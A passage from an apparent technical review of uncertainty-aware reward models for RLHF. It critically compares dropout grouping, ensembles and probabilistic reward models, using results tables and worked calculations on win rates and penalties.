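They scored each response four times with 2% of the units switched off. Their method then groups responses whose rewards are probably within a tolerance Δ of each other and gives each group a whole-number reward. The table shows results on the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. The figure is the average of two percentages, one for telling good answers from bad ones and one for treating equally good answers alike.

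| Reward model | Ordinary score | Average of four dropout scores | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 63.3 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.7 |

Averaging over dropout masks helped none of the models and clearly harmed one, whereas averaging supplied much of the benefit in ensembles. Each masked version is the same trained model with parts removed, so averaging them does not combine independent training runs.

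Viswanathan and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning, so theirs is one of the few tests of dropout on optimized outputs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against each reward model, using two strengths of KL penalty and three seeds. On mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks, the grouped rewards beat the ordinary ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never worse by that margin. A few runs collapsed. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, accuracy on the MATH benchmark averaged 33.4% with the grouped rewards and 51.6% with the ordinary ones, but the seeds varied too much for this to count as a difference.

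These gains do not show that dropout variance identifies errors. Two responses can share a group only if the probability that their rewards differ by less than Δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 or 0.8. With Δ at 10 and the threshold at 0.8, as for the Skywork models, two responses can share a group when their scores differ by up to 8.8 if each reward has a dropout standard deviation of 1, but only up to 6.4 if each has a standard deviation of 3. More uncertainty makes a tie less likely, so the method preserves differences between uncertain scores that a cautious method would discount.

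The benefit therefore probably comes from the tolerance, which removes small differences from the reward. The paper does not include the obvious comparison, a fixed tolerance without dropout. Viswanathan and colleagues were also surprised to find that taking more dropout samples did not improve results. With four samples, the typical error of a variance estimate is about 80% of the variance, so more samples should have helped if the variance mattered much.

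### Direct comparisons on optimized outputs

The closest thing to a side-by-side test during reinforcement learning is from 2025. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a mean reward and a standard deviation. They compared it with an ensemble of five ordinary reward models and with a Bayesian multi-head model, which has several heads on one network.

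Sun and colleagues first checked whether uncertainty rose on unfamiliar data. They tested reward models trained on general preference data, using chat responses from RewardBench and five other datasets covering mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The ensemble and the multi-head model gave nearly the same average uncertainty on all six. Their own model gave higher uncertainty on the five unfamiliar datasets.

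This is a poor result for ensembles, and a more direct one than most, because five full models could have disagreed about Japanese text. But differences in the models' zero points could also explain it. Training on comparisons doesn't fix a reward model's zero point, so if the members' zero points differed, those offsets could dominate the spread on every dataset and hide any real increase. Averages over whole datasets also can't show whether the ensemble disagreed most about the responses it scored wrongly.

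Sun and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO, using each reward model in turn. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. The starting policy won 14.6% of the time.

| Reward | Training step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
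| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Multi-head model, lower reward | 832 | 40.7% |
| Sun and colleagues' model with penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

All three ensemble rules delayed the peak by 40%, but only the worst-case rule raised it, by just 1.2 points. A policy that merely moved more slowly would also peak later at the same height. The variance penalty gained less than a point over the plain mean, much less than Coste and colleagues found. The table has no margins of error. Its step counts are all multiples of 64, which suggests that the researchers evaluated the policy only every 64 steps. If so, their own model peaked just one evaluation later than the ensembles.

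The higher peak of Sun and colleagues' model is harder to credit to its uncertainty estimates. They treat a response as more uncertain the more its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by d, the overlap is exp(−d²/8), which is 1 for equal means, 0.32 for a difference of 3 and 0.01 for a difference of 6. With their penalty weight of 10, a response that scores the same as all the others loses 10 points, while one that scores 6 above them loses only 0.1. The penalty therefore favours outliers, including the overrated ones it should catch, until the policy produces so many that they overlap with each other.

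The same definition affects the test on unfamiliar data. A dataset's uncertainty is the average overlap between its responses, so a dataset counts as uncertain when the reward model gives every response about the same score. This may be a reasonable sign that the model cannot judge Japanese text, but it measures something different from the spread of an ensemble, so the two results are hard to compare.

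The Bayesian linear head has been tested only on a small scale on a policy's own responses. Cercola and colleagues used its uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to label, with another reward model in place of human raters. After 1,400 comparisons, their 70-million-parameter reward model was 59.7% accurate, compared with 56.1% when they picked pairs at random. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

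With 3,500 comparisons, the gap grew to 8.6 points (63.5% against 54.9%), but this was a single run, and the random baseline did worse than it had with less data. The best setting in that run gave no weight to the term that seeks out uncertain pairs, so uncertainty entered only through the random posterior draw used to select the first response in each pair. The study did not compare the Bayesian head with an ensemble or dropout, or optimize a policy against the penalized reward.
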